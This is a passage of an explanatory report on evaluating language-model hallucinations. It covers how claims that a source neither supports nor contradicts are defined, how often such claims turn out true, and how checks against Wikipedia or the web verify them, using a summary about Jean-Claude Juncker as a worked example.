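# Checking neutral generated claims against external knowledge bases

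## What is a neutral claim, and why can its source not settle whether it is true?

Language models often write from a text they are given, called the source, such as a news article to summarise, a web page to answer from, or a patient's notes to condense. A reader can break the model's output into claims, which are single statements that are each true or false, and compare each claim with the source. The source may support a claim or contradict it. If it does neither, the claim is neutral. For example, a summary may add a person's job or the year of an election when neither appears in the article, and these details may be correct or invented.

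Many papers on language models call such claims "extrinsic hallucinations", but researchers use that phrase in several conflicting senses. "Neutral" has a more consistent meaning and comes from natural language inference, a task that computational linguists studied well before current models.

### Premise and hypothesis

In natural language inference, a person or a program reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected some 570,000 labelled pairs with the help of about 2,500 online workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption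 "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of the first, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" of the second and "The pets are sitting on a couch" of the third. The caption about the puppies is neutral because someone would need to see the photo, not just the original caption, to know whether there was a stick.

For a source D and a claim s, the relations are these:

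- **D entails s.** In every situation in which D is true, s is true. The source supports the claim.
- **D entails not-s.** In every situation in which D is true, s is false. The source contradicts the claim.
- **D entails neither s nor not-s.** D could be true with s true, and D could equally be true with s false. The claim is neutral.

Working definitions are looser than this. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues), part of a series of contests for inference programs, counts a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge, but the text does not entail a hypothesis that this knowledge establishes on its own. This restriction is easy to forget when the claim is a familiar fact, because a checker who already knows the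 fact will be inclined to mark it as supported.

The line between neutral and the other classes is also somewhat unclear. When Bowman and colleagues had five people label the same pairs, agreement was lowest for "neutral". Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Part of the difficulty is knowing whether two sentences concern the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are neutral if they describe different ones. A summary is supposed to describe the events in its article, so it is normally right to assume that both describe the same event.

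### Mr Juncker's office

On 9 September 2015, Jean-Claude Juncker presented to the European Parliament a plan for distributing 120,000 more asylum seekers among EU countries. The BBC's *Migrant crisis*, a report from that day, opens with the words "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" and uses only "Mr Juncker" after that.

The article later became part of XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles for training and testing summarisation programs. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that the reference summary in XSum, which a program should try to match, is the journalist's introductory sentence. The program receives the rest of the article. Journalists tend to give a person's full name and office in that first sentence, so the program receives an article that mentions Mr Juncker without introducing him,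 while its training examples reward it for introducing people anyway.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) includes a summary by the language model BART that begins "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker has set out his proposals". The text that BART received contained neither his office nor his first name, but both are correct. Euronews' *EU's Juncker urges governments to accept refugee quota plan* (2015), published the same day, calls him the "European Commission chief".

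Now suppose that the summary had begun "European Commission Vice-President Jean-Claude Juncker". This is false, since Juncker was the Commission's president and Frans Timmermans its first vice-president. But the article without its opening sentence does not contradict it. The remaining text could be word for word the same whether Juncker was president or a vice-president presenting the plan on the Commission's behalf. A procedure whose only inputs are the article and the claim must therefore return the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict of "true" or "false" will be wrong in one of them.

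A more capable model or a more patient annotator will make fewer mistakes in comparing claims with articles, but a comparison without mistakes would still label both offices neutral. If a program rates "President" above "Vice-President", it has used evidence from outside the article, most likely other texts about Juncker in its training data, and nobody can inspect that evidence.

The example is imperfect because the article contains a clue to Juncker's office. According to the BBC's text, he set out the Commission's priorities in an annual "state of the union" address. A reader who knows that the Commission's president gives this address could work out his office, and under the contest rule described above, the article would supply part of the evidence. The false variant stays within the Commission for the same reason, since "European Council President" would fit poorly with a speech on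 the Commission's priorities. Still, the article doesn't mention who gives the address, and Cao and colleagues treat the office as absent from the source. The first name is a clearer example because nothing in the remaining text helps determine whether Mr Juncker is Jean-Claude or Jean-Marc.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A text is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Maynez and colleagues made this distinction in their study of summaries, and Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted it in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. The survey also cites work that treats the source itself as the "fact", which makes "factual" mean the same as "faithful". Readers of older papers on summarisation therefore have to check which meaning is intended.

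The two questions can come apart in either direction. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, imagine a source that puts the founding of Google in 2001. A model that answers "1998" is right about the world and unfaithful to its source; a model that repeats "2001" is faithful and wrong. With the Juncker article for the remaining cases, all the combinations look like this:

| | True of the world | False of the world |
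|---|---|---|
| **Source supports the claim** | Mr Juncker addressed the European Parliament | Google was founded in 2001 |
| **Source contradicts the claim** | Google was founded in 1998 | The plan covers 12,000 additional asylum seekers |
| **Source is neutral** | Mr Juncker is President of the Commission | Mr Juncker is Vice-President of the Commission |

Hajji and colleagues use the Google case to argue against the distinction, which they say makes every correct answer faithful. That objection holds only if each answer gets a single label. If each claim gets separate labels for faithfulness and factuality, "1998" is unfaithful and true.

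Comparing a claim with the source shows which row of the table it belongs in. For the first two rows, this is often enough in practice, because most people summarise documents they have reason to trust, and if the source is accurate, whatever it supports is true and whatever it contradicts is false. For neutral claims, in the bottom row, even a source with no errors leaves both offices open, so other evidence is needed to determine the column, which is whether the claim is true.

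### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

In the older terminology, hallucinations, meaning here content that the source does not support, are either intrinsic or extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material that is not there.

Ji and colleagues distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021. The source can neither support nor contradict an extrinsic hallucination. Their example is a summary in which China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, written from an article that mentions trials but not China. Under these definitions, a claim s is an intrinsic hallucination if the source D entails not-s, and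 an extrinsic one if D entails neither s nor not-s.

The earlier version fits those relations less well, as examples from summaries of an article about Zac Goldsmith show. He had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and one program's summary calls him a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the words are all in the article, but they add that the article does not show whether the claim is true, which makes it neutral. Another program's summary has the name "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because "Nigel" is not in the article. But if the summary is about Zac Goldsmith, the name also contradicts the article. Of their three examples, only the year "2016", which is correct but not in the article, is clearly both extrinsic and neutral.

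Differences of this size would be manageable. Later authors, however, have moved the word "extrinsic" to other reference points altogether.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) define "extrinsic hallucination" in two ways in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In the introduction, it is output that nobody can verify from the source. In the section on definitions, it is output that nobody can verify from the source "or external knowledge bases", so a claim that Wikipedia confirms or refutes would not count. They then replace the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with a division between failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness.

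*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. The paper's reasons are that models now often answer without a source, and that a model should not be faulted for repeating its training data, even if the world has since changed. The paper also widens the intrinsic class to include content that the input does not support, as well as content that contradicts it. Read literally, this makes both of Juncker's offices intrinsic hallucinations when they appear in a summary, whereas Ji and colleagues would call them extrinsic.

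The three definitions give three different answers when applied to the two claims about Juncker. The table covers the case where the external knowledge base is Wikipedia and the training data included his correct office but not the wrong one.

| What makes a claim "extrinsic" | "President" (true) | "Vice-President" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The source neither supports nor contradicts it (Ji and colleagues) | extrinsic | extrinsic |
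| Neither the source nor an external knowledge base can settle it (Huang and colleagues) | not extrinsic | not extrinsic |
| It is inconsistent with the training data, and the input cannot settle it (Bang and colleagues) | not extrinsic | extrinsic |

Newer papers still define extrinsic hallucinations differently. Hajji and colleagues define them by the training data and credit the idea to Ji and colleagues, whose definition concerns only the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also adds inconsistency with the training data to the condition about the input. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey published two months later, refers only to the source. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms and proverbs, describes extrinsic hallucinations as information "unsupported by known facts", which would include the false office and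 exclude the true one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) still found no consensus on what "hallucination" itself means.

The disagreement over definitions also affects reported rates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. Two papers that report rates of extrinsic hallucination may have counted different things, and a method that lowers one rate may not lower the other.

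Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition of hallucination presupposes a reference world, meaning whatever the evaluator has decided to treat as the truth. A claim is true, false or unknown relative to that world. If the reference world is the Juncker article, and the article is not assumed to be complete, the claims about both offices are unknown. If it is instead an accurate list of the Commission's members, one claim is true and the other false, although neither the claims nor anyone's reading of the article has changed.

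From here on, this report follows the substance of Ji and colleagues' definition but avoids their term. A neutral claim is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, whether or not it is true and whatever the training data contained. This report uses "true neutral claim" and "false neutral claim" for what Cao and colleagues call "factual" and "non-factual hallucination". It uses "hallucination" only with the intended sense stated, either "not supported by the source" or "false of the world". A source check tests how a claim relates to its source. A world check tests the claim against evidence from a knowledge base, which can be any body of text or data outside the source, such as Wikipedia, Wikidata, the open web, or a hospital's records. That evidence may support the claim, refute it, or leave it undecided. In the Juncker example, a source check classifies both "President" and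 "Vice-President" as neutral, while a world check that finds the Euronews report has evidence for "President" and against "Vice-President".

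## How often are neutral claims true, and what goes wrong if all are counted as false?

In two studies of news summaries, from 2020 and 2021, the share of neutral claims that were true ranged from about 3% to about 51%, depending on which program wrote the summaries and what the annotators counted as one case. Those programs are long out of date, and the dataset VeriGray is a better guide to recent models, but the same two factors affect any such count.

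The share of neutral claims that are true matters because many evaluations count them all as false without checking them against external knowledge. This mislabels only 3% of neutral claims if 3% are true, but it is no more accurate than random guessing if half are true.

### Two counts from the same set of articles

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 BBC articles at random from XSum and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four by computer programs and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. Annotators then judged whether each of the 1,869 program-written summaries with unsupported content was true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. They counted a summary as true only if they found evidence for all the information in it.

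The table covers summaries with an extrinsic hallucination in this study's sense, which is added material that is usually, but not always, neutral.

| Program | Summaries with an extrinsic hallucination (% of all 500) | Those that were also true (% of all 500) | True share of summaries with an extrinsic hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 63.3 | 2.2 | 3% |
| TConvS2S | 71.5 | 5.0 | 7% |
| TranS2S | 68.1 | 3.4 | 5% |
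| BertS2S | 64.1 | 6.6 | 10% |

The percentages in the third column are shares of all 500 summaries. The 6.6% for BertS2S is therefore 33 true summaries, or 10% of the roughly 320 with an extrinsic hallucination. Across the four programs, about 94% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination failed the truth test, in line with the study's headline finding that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

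Cao and colleagues found a very different balance a year later. They extracted 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, from 800 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked each entity against the article and, if the article did not support it, looked for it online. The articles supported 1,921 of the entities. Another 55 misused something in the article, for example by giving a man's home town, Swansea, as the location of a power station, and the team set these aside.

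That left 862 entities, of which 441 (51%) were true and 421 were false. One summary correctly added Cardiff as a location, which the article did not give. Another wrongly named a café "Waverley".

### Why the two shares differ so much

Part of the gap comes from the unit of counting. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one error makes a summary false however many correct additions it contains. One of their examples is a summary about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid" in "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct and absent from the article, but no Conservative MP has that name, so the summary counts as false. An annotator judging each entity separately would record the year as a true addition and the name as a false one.

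The effect grows with the number of additions. If each neutral detail has a 51% chance of being true, independently of the others, a summary with two such details is entirely true 26% of the time, and one with three, 13% of the time. But BART's summaries averaged only about 1.1 neutral entities each, so this can't explain the whole gap.

The annotators also judged different kinds of content. In the earlier study, the marked passages averaged 6 to 8.5 words, depending on the program. A passage that long usually describes an event or action as well as naming a person or place. Cao and colleagues counted only entities, and observe that the earlier annotators often marked an entire summary when it missed the point of its article. A program that invents an event is probably less likely to be right, by luck or memory, than one that adds a well-known politician's first name.

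The earlier study also counted a summary as true only if all three annotators judged it true. This requirement probably made little difference, because the annotators rarely disagreed about truth (Fleiss's kappa was between 0.88 and 0.91).

The generating model probably matters more. PtGen, TConvS2S and TranS2S learned to summarise without pretraining on a large body of general text. BertS2S started from BERT, a pretrained language model, and its neutral claims were true more often than those of the other three. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge the model picked up in pretraining. BART was also pretrained on general text, then trained further on XSum.

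BART seems to have acquired much of the knowledge behind its true additions in the second stage, from other BBC articles about the same people and places. Cao and colleagues looked at one group of true additions and retrieved the ten most similar training articles for each. The added entity appeared 2.19 times on average in the articles from XSum and 0.77 times in those from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. The same model would presumably add fewer true details and more false ones on a subject that its training data barely covered.

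The second study changed all of these things at once, so the published totals do not show how much each difference contributed. Both shares are also probably somewhat low. Each study counted an addition as true only if there was positive evidence for it, so additions on which the search found nothing were counted as false. Each study also included some additions that the article contradicts. These are not neutral, and they are false if the article is accurate.

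### The shortcut applied to news summaries

Counting every neutral claim as false would mark most of the journalists' own summaries as containing a falsehood. By the same unanimous marking, 73.1% of them contained an extrinsic hallucination, a higher share than for any of the four programs. This is unsurprising, since XSum's reference summaries are the articles' own opening sentences. Maynez and colleagues presumed these sentences to be true and left them out of the second round, so nobody measured how many were, but it is hard to believe that nearly three in four BBC articles in the sample opened with a falsehood.

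Counting all neutral claims as false can also change which program looks best. PtGen's summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations slightly less often than BertS2S's, at 63.3% compared with 64.1%. If the true summaries are no longer counted as errors, the figures fall to 61.1% for PtGen and 57.5% for BertS2S, so BertS2S does better. PtGen could copy words from the article, which kept it close to the text but gave it little chance of adding correct information.

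Cao and colleagues tested almost exactly this shortcut as a baseline for their own method. The baseline looks for each entity in the article and labels any missing entity both unsupported and false. Its support labels were correct for 92.9% of the entities in their test set, but its truth labels were correct for only 81.3%.

Better reading of the article would not have closed that gap. Even if a source check sorted every entity in the full dataset correctly, excluding the 55 that the team discarded, the rule would still label all 441 true additions as false, and its accuracy on truth would be 84%. That figure overstates how well the rule works, because two thirds of the entities are easy cases that the article supports. Among the neutral entities alone, the rule is right 49% of the time.

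### Answers that say more than the reference

The same mistake can enter researchers' ground-truth labels. Developers of hallucination detectors often test them on questions with short reference answers. A language model answers the questions, an automatic labeller compares each answer with the reference, and the developers score their detector against those labels. The model never sees the reference, so it is not a source in the sense used so far. But when an answer includes claims that the reference doesn't cover, the labeller, like a source check, can't determine from the reference whether those claims are true.

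Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set out two criteria that such a labeller might follow. For an answer *a* and a reference *R*, a value of 1 means that the answer receives the label "hallucination":

- **Reference faithfulness.** *y*_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim *c* that *R* does not entail.
- **Factual correctness.** *y*_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim *c* such that *R* entails not-*c*, or such that *c* is specific and false.

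A specific claim here is one with a detail that someone can look up, such as a name, date or number. Under the first criterion, a hallucination is a claim that the reference doesn't support, while under the second it is, roughly, a claim that is false. A vague or evasive answer can pass the second criterion even if it is useless.

One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered correctly and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The table shows a shortened form of that answer and three made-up alternatives.

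| Answer | *y*_faith | *y*_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |

The criteria give different results only in the second row, where the answer adds a true claim that the reference doesn't cover. This difference matters more the more often models write such answers, and verbose models write them very often.

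To measure the effect, the team took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question, giving 900 answers. A human annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, starting from the reference and using Wikipedia or a web search where the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3%. By the first annotator's labels, 401 answers were hallucinations under the second criterion and 499 were not.

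The team then had language models label the same answers under different instructions. In the faithfulness prompt, the team defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and told the models not to use external knowledge. In the factual-correctness prompt, it distinguished claims missing from the reference from claims that contradict it, and specified that correct additional details are not hallucinations.

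Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of Llama's answers, 127 of Gemma's and 144 of Mistral's. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the numbers fell to 20, 16 and 40. The result for Mistral is the most extreme, since under the faithfulness prompt GPT-5.4 flagged all but three of the 147 answers that the human annotator had found free of hallucinations.

| Labelling method | Good answers wrongly flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
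|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 54 | 58 |
| Inference model, standard threshold | 468 | 6 |
| Inference model, best threshold | 187 | 120 |

The 381 flags are errors only if the aim is to find false answers. As Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge, they did not collect human labels for faithfulness, and many of these flags may be correct by that standard. GPT-5.4 seems to have mostly followed the first prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer good answers with the same prompt, which suggests that it applied the instruction more loosely, though the study does not establish the reason for the difference. The same prompt can therefore produce labels with different meanings depending on the model, which is a problem for anyone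 building a benchmark.

The second prompt also led to more missed hallucinations. GPT-5.4 missed 47 under it, up from 4, because it no longer flagged additions automatically and had to decide which were false. The prompt supplied no evidence beyond the reference, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge. A weak model can fail badly at this. When Llama-3-8B judged Mistral's answers under the second prompt, it wrongly flagged only 2 but missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations, so it came close to counting every neutral claim as true.

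The second prompt was also longer than the first and included a decision tree, so the improvement might have come mostly from clearer instructions rather than the criterion. The team checked this with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, by writing a long version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one. The model wrongly flagged 266 and 317 answers with the two faithfulness prompts, but only 60 and 56 with the two factual prompts, which shows that the criterion made the difference. The extra guidance in the short factual prompt was one sentence saying that absent information is not a hallucination if it is true.

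### An inference model has no way to recover the distinction

The last two rows of the table show results for a program trained for natural language inference. It takes the reference as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis, and flags the answer if the probability of entailment is below 0.5. It wrongly flagged 155 of Llama's answers, 175 of Gemma's and 138 of Mistral's, or 94% of all the good answers, and missed only six hallucinations. It flagged so many good answers because almost any full sentence contains information that a one-word reference can't entail.

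Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. The team tried every setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and chose the one that best matched the human labels, which are not available in real use. The best value was 0.01 for all three models. This cut the wrongly flagged answers to 187 but let through 120 hallucinations. The probability of entailment measures how far the reference supports an answer, and the word "Melbourne" supports neither "capital of Victoria" nor "capital of Queensland", so any threshold accepts both or rejects both.

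Simpler methods that count shared words have a related weakness. Valjakka and colleagues list published detector evaluations that count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, exceeds 0.3 or 0.5. On their own 900 answers, the thresholds that agreed best with the human labels lay between 0.03 and 0.07. If the score is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, a 48-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores about 0.04. At a threshold of 0.3, that answer would count as a hallucination, and a detector that correctly accepted it would be scored as wrong.

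### Removing the additions

The comparison of prompts does not show whether the wrong flags are caused by the additions themselves or by something else in long answers, such as unusual phrasing. To find out, the team took the 140 answers that both human annotators had found free of hallucinations and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core. The model could only delete words, so it could not add claims or rephrase old ones. People who saw neither the reference nor the judge's labels then checked whether each short version still gave the same answer to the question. Two did not, which left 138 pairs. The cuts reduced the average length from 48.4 words to 15.6.

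Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The flag disappeared in 45 cases when the additions were removed, and a new flag appeared in 4. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 21.0 to 38.4 percentage points.

This is good evidence that additions cause many of the wrong flags, although not all of the deleted text was true neutral claims. Ten examples that the team picked at random include an answer that opens with a remark about being "a helpful and honest AI", and another that mostly offers advice on training old dogs. The experiment therefore measures the effect of everything beyond the core answer, including hedges and pleasantries. Additions don't explain every flag, since almost a quarter of the shortened answers still received one.

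There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. The answers came from three small models, and short references are an extreme case because a one-word text doesn't address most claims. A news article or a patient's notes would support much more of what a model writes. Longer answers were also harder for the judges. Under the factual prompt, the three judges that agreed most with the annotator overall still disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. In other settings, the error should be in the same direction but probably at different rates.

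### Lay summaries of scientific papers

Long sources can produce the same effect if the task invites additions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. It used four automatic checkers, FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore, which split a summary into claims and look for evidence on each. In the main test, the checkers used both the source document and web pages as evidence. The team then repeated the test using only the source.

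The five datasets covered Chinese novels, scientific papers, news stories from several outlets, recorded academic talks and EU legal texts. The scores here are averages over the four checkers, with the source as the only evidence. A score of 1 would mean that the checkers found support for every claim they scored.

| Dataset | Material | Human summaries | Average of the five models | Difference |
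|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| SciNews | Scientific papers | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm | News from several outlets | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA | Academic talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum | EU legal texts | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

When claims were checked only against the source, all five models scored higher than the human writers on SciNews. When web evidence counted as well, the human score rose to about its level on the other four datasets, and the human summaries again scored higher than the models'. Using only the source check would have suggested, contrary to the fuller check, that people write less reliable science summaries than language models do.

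SciNews differs from the rest because its summaries explain research papers to readers with no background in the field. A good explanation often needs facts that the paper omits because its intended readers already know them. For example, a paper on a protein may never state what a protein does. In their SciNews prompt, Liu and colleagues invited the models to explain specialised terms, but the models tended to stay closer to the paper than the human writers did, which raised the models' source-only scores.

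The prompts for the other four datasets told the models not to introduce information missing from the source. Plot summaries of novels and digests of regulations also need fewer outside facts. When human writers depart from the source in these tasks, they are less consistently adding background, so excluding web evidence does not particularly disadvantage them. Human writers ranked first whether or not web evidence was included.

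Liu and colleagues go further and say that people tend to add outside material deliberately, as context, while models tend to add it by fabrication. The scores are consistent with this, but they don't measure intentions or show which individual additions are true. Web evidence may also have inflated the later recovery, because the human summaries in SciNews were already public. A search for a claim from one of them could return the summary under test or an article that repeats it. Such a page would seem to confirm the claim without being independent evidence, and it would raise the human writers' scores more than the models'. The reversal under the source-only test does not depend on web evidence.

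### When support from the source is the right target

One objection is that many tasks require the output to stick to a source. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says. If the summary adds a correct statement about contract law, the reader may still mistake it for one of the terms. In such a task, a checker that flags every unsupported claim is working correctly.

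Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to benchmarks that aim to measure factual correctness, and accept that faithfulness is often the intended target in summarisation and in answering from retrieved documents. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether summaries may contain true additions. Their own view was that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. Whether additions are acceptable may depend on the task, since the prompts in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* ruled them out for EU law but invited explanations for popular science.

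The reply justifies labelling neutral claims "unsupported", but not labelling them "false" or reporting that a model "gets facts wrong" in some percentage of cases when the evaluator has only compared its output with a source. A developer can reject all neutral claims as a matter of policy without believing they are all untrue.

Whether that policy is sensible depends partly on the shares at the start of this section. Let *p* be the share of neutral claims that are true, *T* the harm done by deleting a true one, and *F* the harm done by leaving a false one in. Deleting all neutral claims costs *pT* per claim on average, and keeping them all costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Deletion is the better policy if

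*F*/*T* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

With the counts from Cao and colleagues, the right-hand side is 441/421, or about 1.05, so deletion is better if leaving in a false entity is even slightly worse than losing a true one. With the pooled figures from Maynez and colleagues, which concern whole summaries, it is about 0.07, so deletion is better unless losing a true summary is about fifteen times as bad as keeping a false one. For a summary of a patient's record, where an invented diagnosis could do serious harm, most people would delete under either set of figures. For a lay summary of a scientific paper, the true additions do much to make the text readable, so *T* is high.

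If about half of neutral claims are true, deleting them all discards roughly as many true claims as false ones, and keeping them all admits the same mix. A world check is most useful in this case, provided it can tell true claims from false ones without using too many resources.

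## How does a check against Wikipedia work, step by step?

A check against Wikipedia takes a claim, finds passages in the encyclopedia that bear on it, and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it undecided. If the text has a source, a source check can run first, so that the search handles only neutral claims. The complete procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
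2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Compare each claim with the source and pass on the neutral ones.
4. Find a page that is likely to cover the fact.
5. Pick the most relevant passages.
6. Judge the claim against those passages.
7. Combine the verdicts into a score.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) had people judge 185,445 short claims against Wikipedia and introduced the three verdicts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to long machine-written texts by splitting them into small facts. In 2024, *SAFE* and *VeriScore* replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also filtered out unverifiable sentences. *FaStFact* (2025) added ways to use fewer searches.

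The accuracy figures from before 2025 are outdated because they come from models that nobody would now choose for the job, but the steps themselves are still in use. Liu and colleagues ran FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact on summaries by current models, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

This section checks BART's summary about Jean-Claude Juncker twice, once with the correct office, "President", and once with the invented "Vice-President". The example is worked by hand, and its search steps follow the system in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025), which was built for a contest on finding false passages in chatbot answers in 14 languages.

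### Splitting the text into claims

A sentence is usually too large to check as a whole, because part of it may be right and part wrong. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT write short biographies, its sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The team therefore split each sentence into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, produced the initial splits, and human annotators corrected them.

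The Juncker summary splits into five claims:

- Juncker's first name is Jean-Claude.
- He is President of the European Commission. (In the false version, he is its Vice-President.)
- He has set out proposals for dealing with the migrant crisis.
- He did so in a speech to members of the European Parliament.
- He said that Europe cannot house all the misery in the world.

Splitting text too finely can produce claims that overlap or aren't worth checking. SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged, and Song and colleagues found that it split one statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, into four overlapping claims: the house is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one mistake would count three times, while the trivial claim that it is a place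 would still count as correct. SAFE also produced "3.2 is a number", which is not worth checking, and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which can't be checked.

VeriScore extracts only "verifiable claims", leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim describes one event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The filter seems to work, since GPT-4's answers yielded 2.08 claims per sentence for biographies but only 0.03 for short stories. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the raters had to favour the list with the least unverifiable content and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's own relevance filter to save time and money.

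Some statements can't be split without losing some of their meaning. One VeriScore example is the claim that Chuck Norris's karate victories in 1968 "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victories and the reputation separately and still have no evidence that one strengthened the other. Such statements are more common outside biographies. FActScore's claims, which come from biographies, average 7 words, while VeriScore's claims from answers to "explain it like I'm five" questions average 12.

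### Making each claim stand alone

When a claim is taken out of its sentence, it may no longer be clear whom or what it is about. For example, FActScore's splitter can produce "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This is fine if the checker is also given the name of the biography's subject, but the claim is useless as a web search. SAFE uses a language model to revise such claims in a separate step. VeriScore resolves the references during extraction by giving the model up to three sentences before the current one and up to one after it. Song and colleagues estimated that SAFE's revision and relevance prompts alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims at 2024 prices.

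The claim about Juncker needs a date as well as his name, because he left office on 30 November 2019. "Juncker is President of the Commission" was true when the news report BART summarized appeared, but it is false today. With the date, the claim becomes "Jean-Claude Juncker was President of the European Commission on 9 September 2015." The date comes from the news report, not the summary, so the rewriting program needs both.

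Rewriting can also introduce errors. Given "Commission Vice-President Juncker", a language model may replace the wrong title with the correct one, "President". The search would then confirm the corrected claim, and the summary's error would go undetected. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) have the model copy claims word for word to avoid checking "silently corrected paraphrases". But copying leaves pronouns unresolved and missing dates unfilled. A reasonable compromise is to store both the copied and rewritten claims, and reject any rewrite that changes more than references and dates.

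The rewrite can also carry over an error from elsewhere in the text. If the summary had called him "Jean-Marc Juncker" but given the right office, the rewritten claim about his office would include the wrong first name, and the search might find nobody. Annotators in the FActScore study handled similar cases in biographies by labelling a fact "irrelevant" if it depended on an earlier unsupported fact.

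Developers are still working on these problems. *ElementCheck* (2026), a recent method for checking long texts, includes two claim-refining tools among its baselines. DnDScore handles splitting and rewriting together, and VeriFact adds missing context or related facts to claims after extraction.

### Comparing the claims with the source

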